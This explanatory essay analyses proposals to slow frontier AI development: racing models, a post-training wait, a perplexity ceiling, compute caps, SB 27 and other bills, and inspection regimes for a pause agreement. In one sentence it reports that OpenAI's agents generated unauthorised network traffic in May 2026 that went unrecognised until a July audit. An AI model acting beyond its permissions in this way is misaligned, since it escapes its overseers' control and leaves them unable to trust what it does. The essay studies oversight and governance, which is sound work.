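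Even good monitoring can undermine an agreement to stop. In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that stops can't start again, and each may wait to see the other stop first. If detection is fairly quick, a firm loses little by waiting, so an agreement under which both would have stopped at once can fail. When detection is very quick, the agreement works again. If the firms have little trust in each other's good sense, they race until disaster strikes.

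More competitors usually make a race less safe and harder to slow. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), splitting the same resources among more firms shifts spending from safety to speed. Above a certain number of firms, they race even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off. Trust also becomes harder, because if each of five rivals is independently 90 percent likely to keep a promise, the chance that all five will is only 59 percent. Fudenberg and Koh's two-firm models are therefore probably too optimistic for an industry with at least five serious competitors in several countries.

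### Guessed payoffs and divided players

Nobody knows what numbers to put into these models. In the opening example, the threshold is 25 percent or 5 percent depending on how bad a catastrophe is compared with winning, which nobody can measure. A country and its leader may also weigh the two differently. A commenter on *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* pointed out that for one person, getting superintelligence quickly could mean living almost forever instead of dying of old age.

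Leaders also may not believe in the danger. Suppose a catastrophe has a payoff of −900, and one side puts its chance at 10 percent and the other at 1 percent. The sceptic expects a payoff of 90 from racing alone and only 50 from a mutual pause, so it races. The other side knows this and races too, although it would have preferred a mutual pause. Amodei and Musk have both put the danger at 10 percent or more. In this example, that would make a pause attractive to them if a catastrophe were at least four times as bad as winning is good. But Trump has called the fear of AI destroying humanity a hoax. Abraham and colleagues assume that the two countries see the same danger, as do Roussel and colleagues, and both groups acknowledge that this may be wrong.

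Developers who take the danger seriously may still disagree about which systems are safe. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that the least cautious may then decide the outcome for everyone. If each of five developers has an independent 20 percent chance of mistaking a dangerous system for a safe one, the chance that at least one will go ahead is 67 percent.

People may not weigh risks as the models assume either. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of people played a race in which an unsafe choice moved a player forward one and a half steps instead of one, but could lose them their winnings. Players took about as many risks when the highest possible chance of losing was 90 percent as when it was 60 percent. They were more likely to choose the unsafe option after their opponent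 had done so, and falling behind tended to have the same effect. The researchers looked for these patterns only after their original predictions failed, and unsafe choices endangered only the player who made them, so the experiment is only modest evidence about AI companies. But if leaders react the same way, seeing rivals slow down could do more to reduce risk-taking than another warning about the danger.

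Finally, firms and states are made up of people with different aims. Roussel and colleagues point out that an American government also competes for votes every few years, which can favour policies that harm the country in the long run. A president might sign a treaty that the next one abandons, so a rival has to judge the whole political system, not just the president who signed. Companies are divided too, as the signatures on *Pacing the Frontier* suggest.

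## Limits proposed by the end of 2026, and how far they would slow research

On 30 November 2026, Amodei published an essay that turned his September call for a slower pace into an outline for a federal law. He wants the law to require risk assessments, testing and audits, and outside evaluators working within the companies. He also wants a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and some way to control the pace of frontier AI development as a whole. OpenAI's leaders proposed a different limit the same day, and eight days later a California senator introduced a bill with two others.

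### Making a new model wait

Amodei's speed limit would make a developer wait 60 to 90 days after training a stronger model before using it to develop the next one. Developers would normally start straight away. Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days for itself, which The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) links to pressure from investors. Amodei says the company may lengthen the wait.

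Suppose a developer needs 120 days to build each model with the help of the previous one. If all work stops during a 75-day wait, the cycle takes 195 days, or about 1.6 times as long. But researchers would carry on with the older model. If they work 60 percent as fast with it as with the new one, the wait costs them only 40 percent of the time it lasts:

cycle = 120 days + wait × (1 − 0.6)

| Wait | Cycle if all work stops | Cycle if work continues with the older model |
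| --- | --- | --- |
| 14 days | 134 days (1.12×) | 126 days (1.05×) |
| 60 days | 180 days (1.5×) | 144 days (1.2×) |
| 75 days | 195 days (1.63×) | 150 days (1.25×) |
| 90 days | 210 days (1.75×) | 156 days (1.3×) |

The 120 days and the 60 percent are assumptions. On these numbers, Anthropic's own wait would slow it by about 5 percent.

A wait slows research more when each model is a big improvement on the last. If researchers work only a tenth as fast with the older model, they lose 67.5 days of progress during a 75-day wait. The wait would therefore slow ordinary research only a little, but it would do much more to slow a runaway feedback loop, which Amodei wants to prevent.

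The wait also has to be long enough for someone to notice a problem. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that OpenAI's engineers saw some of their agents' unauthorised traffic in May 2026 but didn't understand its wider significance until an audit in July. A two-week wait would probably have ended long before the audit, but 60 to 90 days might have been enough.

An evaluator checking that a company keeps to the rule would need to see which models its researchers use and for what. The company could try to get around the rule by making many small updates and calling none of them a new model. It could also let the new model do research that is labeled as safety work but also improves training. If customers can use the model during the wait, one of them might do AI research with it and sell the results to the company.

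Anthropic will also extend the delay to its next pretraining run beyond January if it isn't satisfied with its safety and security by then. According to The Straits Times, Amodei said the delay had freed staff for security work and helped the company repair more than 18,000 flaws in its own systems. This is some evidence that a company can turn extra time into safety work, though the count doesn't show how serious the flaws were.

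### A limit on how well models predict text

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman argue that keeping people in control is a reason both to build AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They want the limits to rise as developers show that their safeguards are good enough. Pachocki (2026) had suggested a yardstick the week before in *Perplexity and Intelligence*.

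A pretrained model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Its perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options it is choosing between, so a model that always gives the right token a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2. Loss is the logarithm of perplexity, and both fall as the model improves. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives OpenAI's loss as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 when its models began solving open problems in mathematics. Pachocki puts the next new capabilities at 0.68 to 0.7. If these losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, they correspond to perplexities of about 2.7, 2.1 and 2.0.

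Developers would agree not to go below a certain loss until they could monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet some concrete standard. They may not have long to agree. At the pace of OpenAI's models since February 2026, loss falls from 0.76 to 0.69 in a little over five months, compared with about three years at the earlier pace.

Kaplan replied for Anthropic four days after Altman and Brockman's essay. He values loss as a research tool because it helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he thinks a limit based on it would miss much of what makes models capable, be easy to game, and push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be more dangerous. Each company also measures loss on its own code, so nobody can compare the figures directly.

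Loss misses much of the difference in capability between some of OpenAI's models. GPT-4o and o1 have about the same loss, near 0.904, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) adds o3, a later reasoning model with roughly the same loss and a score of 149. It also relays Anthropic's point that developers could use the time under a cap to find better training methods, then apply them as soon as the cap rose.

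Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* tries to measure how much progress a cap would leave. It uses 19 reasoning models that anyone can download, released between January 2025 and July 2026, to fit a line that predicts a model's score on Epoch AI's index from its release date and the perplexity of its pretrained base model. At a fixed perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open models overall. A cap would therefore leave about 52 percent of the old pace (95 percent confidence interval: 35 to 75 percent).

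Epoch AI puts the trend for the best models of any kind at 16.6 points a year. If the same share applied to them, a cap on pretraining would reduce that to about 8.6 points a year, close to the pace before reasoning models. Ivanov considers this reduction the most that a cap could achieve, because developers would move people and chips to the other stages, which would probably then improve faster than they did in his data.

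Some of Kaplan's objections have remedies. An outside evaluator could make the figures comparable by testing every company's pretrained models on the same unpublished text. Ivanov found that it mattered little whether he measured perplexity on code, web pages or a mixture. Gaming the measure is harder to deal with. Ivanov points out that a model that never produces the letter Z has infinite perplexity, however capable it is. Less obviously, a developer might move some of its data from pretraining to a later stage and report a worse loss for an equally capable model.

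### Caps on research compute

A government could instead limit research compute. Economists often assume that research has diminishing returns, so that the speed of progress is proportional to the square root of research compute. Under that assumption, halving the compute would slow progress by 29 percent (√0.5 ≈ 0.71). To halve the speed of progress, a government would have to cut compute by three-quarters. If it cut compute by nine-tenths, progress would still continue at 32 percent of its original speed.

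The calculation assumes that a cap leaves researchers' labour unchanged, which was reasonable when people did nearly all the work. But AI agents run on the same chips as the experiments, so a cap that covers both uses also reduces labour. In the extreme case where agents do all the work, Tadepalli's formula (labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45) implies that halving compute halves both inputs, and therefore progress. A cap would thus slow developers more as they automated more of their research.

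A cap on research compute can be a fixed amount or a share of a developer's total compute. A cap set as a share is easier to meet without cutting research. In the first half of 2026, research accounted for about 80 percent of Anthropic's combined spending on research compute and serving customers. A cap of 40 percent would halve the company's research compute if its total stayed the same. But Anthropic could also comply by keeping its research compute the same and spending six times as much on serving customers, perhaps by cutting prices. That would be expensive at first, though it might win customers from rivals. A share also lets research compute grow as fast as the company's total, so progress would be slower than without the cap but could still speed up.

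### What better algorithms do to a compute limit

Any limit written in operations becomes looser as methods improve. Suppose a law leaves alone all models that take fewer than 10^25 operations to train, and that the models it is really worried about took 10^26. A developer could match them under the threshold as soon as training became ten times as efficient. The wait depends on the yearly gain in efficiency, for which Epoch AI's plausible range is 2 to 50 times and its best guess is 10:

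| Efficiency gain per year | Time until a run of 10^25 operations matches today's 10^26 |
| --- | --- |
| 2× | 3.3 years |
| 3× | 2.1 years |
| 10× | 1 year |
| 50× | 7 months |

A regulator could lower the threshold each year to keep up with better methods. The best guess is that it would fall a thousandfold in three years, and a rule that had applied to a handful of companies would then apply to many universities and start-ups. A cap on experiments would also slow the search for better methods, so thresholds would become obsolete more slowly, but nobody knows by how much.

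The main attraction of a limit on perplexity is that perplexity falls whether a model improves through more chips or better pretraining methods. For this reason, one METR employee, quoted by Mowshowitz, called it directionally much better than a limit on compute alone. But a perplexity limit leaves out reinforcement learning, which a cap on all research compute covers. A government that used both would close the most obvious gap in each, but would have two sets of measurements to argue about.

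### Who has the power to stop

The Rupture Brief objects that the companies are drafting the ceiling themselves and would measure it on their own private code. Neither Pachocki's essay nor Altman and Brockman's provides for outside checks. Altman and Brockman wrote that OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September at a real competitive disadvantage, but the company decided for itself when to pause and when to resume. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls their two principles a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. His criticism is unfair to the idea of a ceiling that rises with safeguards, which could be strict if someone independent judged the safeguards, but it has merit when the developers are the judges.

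Embedded evaluators are the proposed remedy, and Anthropic has begun working with some. They make other limits harder to evade, because they can see how a company uses its newest model and its chips, but they don't slow research directly. A company that invites its own evaluators can restrict what they see or publish, as Anthropic did with METR, and the evaluators have no power to halt anything.

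Rosenbacke and colleagues start from this gap. In *Who Can Say No?*, they point out that companies build and decide, while outsiders can ask, warn or publish but not stop. They propose three measures:

- A named person takes responsibility for every consequential decision, in a record that also shows who objected beforehand and what happened to the objection.
- An outside supervisor has the authority to stop training or use of a system.
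- Each company publishes two numbers, the time it takes to build a system and the time it takes to check one.

Suppose a company finishes a model every 60 days and needs 90 days to check one. After 360 days it has built six models and checked four. If a supervisor didn't let it start a new model until it had checked the last one, each cycle would take at least 90 days. This limit would let the company go faster as it got better at checking. It would also tempt the company to check less thoroughly, so the supervisor would have to decide what counts as a check.

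Rosenbacke and colleagues ask for much less than this at first. They want companies to publish who holds each power, when the arrangement began, how many decisions changed after a challenge, and whether anyone has used or tested the power to stop work. One company could do that within a week, without revealing its methods or slowing down. Contracts that give an outsider that power would come next, and then laws. The researchers looked at fifty older mechanisms, such as referees and the cord that lets any worker stop a Toyota production line, and found that almost all began as one rule that one party adopted alone.

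Publication alone would hardly change the pace of research. It might make executives more cautious, because each overridden warning would appear with the name of the executive who overrode it. Rosenbacke and colleagues recognise that this could go wrong, as when a surgeon keeps his death rate low by refusing the sickest patients, so they want reviews to judge how people made a decision rather than how it turned out. The supervisor's stop is the step that could slow a company against its will, but a company has little commercial reason to sign a contract that includes one unless its rivals do the same.

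### The bills in Congress and California

Three proposals were before members of Congress by 4 December 2026, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). None is law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. In California, Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, on 8 December.

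| Proposal | Status in December 2026 | What it could do to the pace |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Revised, not passed | Government can block a dangerous model, but no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Not passed | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft with one Republican backer | Government can require limits on how fast capabilities grow, but most measures take 18 months to start |
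| SB 27 (California) | Introduced 8 December | Cap on research compute and delay on internal use from 1 April 2027, both with the numbers still blank |

Approval before release would delay products more than research, because a developer could use an unapproved model internally to build the next one. The SAFE AI draft goes further than the other two federal proposals. It would place government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to third parties. A delay of 18 months is a long time if AI research is speeding up.

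In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Amodei as wanting any federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and as opposing any weakening of existing liability. All three proposals are consistent with the first position. Parekh (2026) notes in *AI* that Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January. This improves the prospects of such bills, but Trump could still veto them, and any bill that hasn't passed when the old Congress ends will have to be reintroduced.

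In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) describes SB 53, California's existing transparency law, as a way to produce evidence for later policies. Ziosi says the state still has to respond to the possibility that AI will fully automate AI research. SB 27 is aimed at that possibility.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed account of the bill in *Analyzing SB 27*. They work with the AI Futures Project, want a slowdown, and have advised one of the bill's co-sponsors, but they list many weaknesses in the bill. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^25 operations and spent over $1 billion in a year on frontier research. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* had proposed very similar thresholds in June for rules about releasing models, but would also have covered companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue.

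Such a developer could use only a set share of its compute for frontier research, including training, experiments and the agents that do research. It would also have to wait a set time after the last change to a model before using that model to automate frontier research. During the wait, it could still train the model further, test it, sell access to it and use it for safety and security. Lifland and colleagues expect the cap to slow research immediately and the delay to matter more once AI has automated research. From July 2027, a state office could also limit the pace of research in other ways or require a minimum amount of compute for safety.

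Both limits exempt models trained with fewer than 10^25 operations. Lifland and colleagues think a new model below that threshold could probably already beat the larger, months-old models still available under the delay. A company could then do its AI research with a series of small new models, and the rule would hardly slow it. Lifland and colleagues want legislators to remove or revise the exemption.

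They also worry that start-ups could use the newest models for AI research without counting towards the big developers' caps, and then pass on what they learn. Each developer could choose its own way of counting operations, and so could pick the method that makes its research look smallest. The reported compute would not need an independent check until October 2028, 18 months after the cap begins. The attorney general could seek fines for each day of each violation, up to $1 million or a share of global revenue, whichever is greater, but the bill leaves that share blank too.

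Lifland and colleagues think SB 27 might delay research by a year or so, though they call that estimate quite optimistic. They also fear the bill will come too late. One of them expects AI to surpass human AI researchers by about May 2027, a month after the limits would begin. The bill's two most important numbers, the length of the delay and the size of the cap, are missing, so nobody can calculate how much it would slow research. A 14-day delay and a cap slightly below current use would barely matter, while a six-month delay and a cap of 10 percent would probably change the whole industry.

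A rule that binds only American companies also affects the race with China. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) modelled a leading country six months ahead of a follower that does not slow down. In the model, delaying the use of new models for research made the leader's own projects safer but increased the danger to the world, because it slowed the leader most at the end, when the follower could catch up and have very capable AI too. But the leader could cut capability research to just under 1 percent of its compute without being overtaken, because four-fifths of the follower's initial progress came from learning what the leader had done. If China depends less on American ideas than the follower does on the leader's in the model, the United States cannot slow down as much on its own without being overtaken.

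### Counting chips and auditing training runs

Pachocki told MIT Technology Review in December that "we must establish a stopping point". Dellinger (2026), in *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Floats an AI Stopping Point*, quotes him as calling this a hard coordination problem for the industry and, more importantly, between countries. An agreement between countries needs inspections, because no government can send its regulators into another country's companies.

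The AI Futures Project's Plan A describes what such inspections might involve. Each country declares its compute, and inspectors count the chips and audit the data centres. Developers train models only in audited clusters, and research is open enough for the other side to follow.

Counting chips limits how much computing a country could do in secret, but not what it does with declared chips. If each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second and achieves 40 percent of that in practice, 10,000 chips can do a training run of 10^25 operations in a month. Smugglers may have brought at least that many into China in 2024, so inspectors who missed one year's smuggling could miss a cluster large enough for such a run. Records from chip factories would help, because inspectors could compare the chips made and sold with the chips declared.

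Audits of training runs cover declared chips. If a data centre could have performed 10^26 operations in three months and its logs account for only 7 × 10^25, inspectors would ask what happened to the other 3 × 10^25. They could also rerun small, randomly chosen parts of a logged training run to check that the log is genuine. But a run that seems to serve customers might be producing data for reinforcement learning, and an improved algorithm may hardly show in the number of operations.

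Inspections can also threaten security, because an inspector who sees enough of a training run to rule out cheating may learn how to copy it. Political scientists have given this danger as a reason why arms control agreements are rare. Gan's model includes the financial cost of monitoring but not this danger.

### A five-year pause and the agreement clock

Under Plan A, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. They pause frontier development in 2035, when AI has reached the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. Barnett and Scher propose a halt with no fixed end. They think it carries a lower risk of losing control than a national project, light regulation or mutual threats of sabotage, but they rate the risk of locking in a bad regime as medium and say a halt isn't a complete strategy. Amodei rejects a general pause, partly because he doesn't want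 authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

Gan asks how long an agreement to pause could last if either country might cheat. The trailing country is six months behind when both stop. If it secretly continues, it needs 12 months to catch up, because it has less and less to copy from a leader that has stopped.

That time shrinks as the pause goes on. Chips keep arriving, and Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months. Under the square-root rule, a secret programme with the same methods can therefore work twice as fast after one year and four times as fast after two. The other country has less time to discover the programme and restart its own. To make cheating unattractive, inspectors have to be able to find a secret programme sooner:

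| Months into the pause | Time a secret programme needs to catch up | Average time in which inspectors have to find it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 12 months | 31 months |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 22 months |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 15 months |
| 60 | about 1.1 months | about 3 months |

The last row extends Gan's equations to the end of a five-year pause. At the start, inspectors can be surprisingly slow, since a cheater that gets caught loses most of what it hoped to gain and a 32 percent chance of being caught in time is enough to deter it. (If it cheated anyway, it would succeed 68 percent of the time.)

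Faster detection costs more. With the payoffs that Gan assumes, the two countries will pay for inspections that take 18 months on average to find a secret programme, but not for faster ones. Those inspections stop being enough 18.9 months into the pause. If both countries also commit to the same safety research and can verify it, the agreement can last 25.5 months. If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement can last 31.8 months. By the same equations, it could last the full five years of Plan A only if monitoring cost about a sixth of what Gan assumes. If monitoring costs twice what Gan assumes, the countries won't agree to pause at all.

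These dates are illustrative. Gan says he has no evidence to guide the values he assigns to survival and to control of the technology. Plan A would also begin its pause with more advanced AI than his example does, so his figures in months don't apply to it exactly. He assumes that a country loses its strategic position once a rival overtakes its frozen models. But in his own example, a leader that waited out a three-year pause while the follower cheated would still be first to build AI that surpasses human scientists, because the follower would have nobody left to copy.

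The benefit of a pause is just as uncertain. In Gan's scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 80 percent if both countries race. A two-year pause with safety research reduces it to 7 percent if the first country to finish can somehow end the danger from the other's project, but only to 79 percent if the other project continues. So the pause would need to include a plan for what the slower country does afterwards.

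Countries could also keep the catch-up time in Gan's model from getting shorter by agreeing to freeze the number of chips, since it shortens as compute grows. Inspectors would then have to watch a few dozen chip factories as well as the data centres, and chipmakers would lose most of their sales for five years. Plan A's two governments would have until 2035 to decide whether to accept those consequences.
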